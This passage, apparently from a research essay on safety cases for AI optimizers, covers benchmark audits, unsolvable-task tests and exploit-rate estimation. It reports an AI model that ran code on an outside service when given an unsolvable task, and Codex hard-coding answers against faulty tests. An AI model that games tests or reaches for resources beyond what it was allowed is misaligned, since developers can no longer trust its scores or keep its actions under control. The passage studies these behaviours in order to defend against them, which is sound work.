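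| Checkable output | Someone measures the figure of merit independently before any step that can't be undone | Held-out tests, a second instrument with different errors, and the smallest fault the check can detect |

A system built on a general language model can't satisfy the first claim. Its developers could still make a safety case, but it would have to rest on the other two claims, and they would need to treat the system as a general agent with a narrow assignment.

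The evaluator needs an audit before the search begins. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past incidents by eight recurring flaws and turns these into a checklist for benchmark designers. The paper's tool, BenchJack, directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat a benchmark. Running the evaluator on a candidate known to be wrong, such as a kernel that returns unwritten memory, is a similar check that takes less work. Neither check can show that no flaws remain, so the safety case should also describe what would happen if an exploit went undetected.

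Developers should also test what the optimizer does when a task has no legitimate solution. The AISI model that ran code on an outside service had been given an unsolvable task, and in the EvilGenie experiments Codex hard-coded answers far more often when the tests were faulty. Anthropic has since added a deliberately unsolvable cybersecurity task to its pre-release tests. Engineers set impossible targets quite often without knowing it, for example by asking for a clock speed that no layout of a circuit can reach. A simple optimizer will return the closest result it found, but a language-model agent may look for another way to raise the score.

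Any estimate of the exploit rate has to account for the size of the search. When agents share an archive, deleting an exploit from it is necessary but may not be enough. Vaid's results suggest also restarting any agent that has already seen the exploit.

Most of these requirements would make sense for a general agent too, but the evidence is easier to collect for a narrow one. An assessor can describe every action open to a chip placer, but nobody can list all the programs that a coding agent might write. Where a small specialized model performs about as well as a language model, as MLGO's neural network did at reducing code size, the easier assessment is a good reason to prefer the specialized model.
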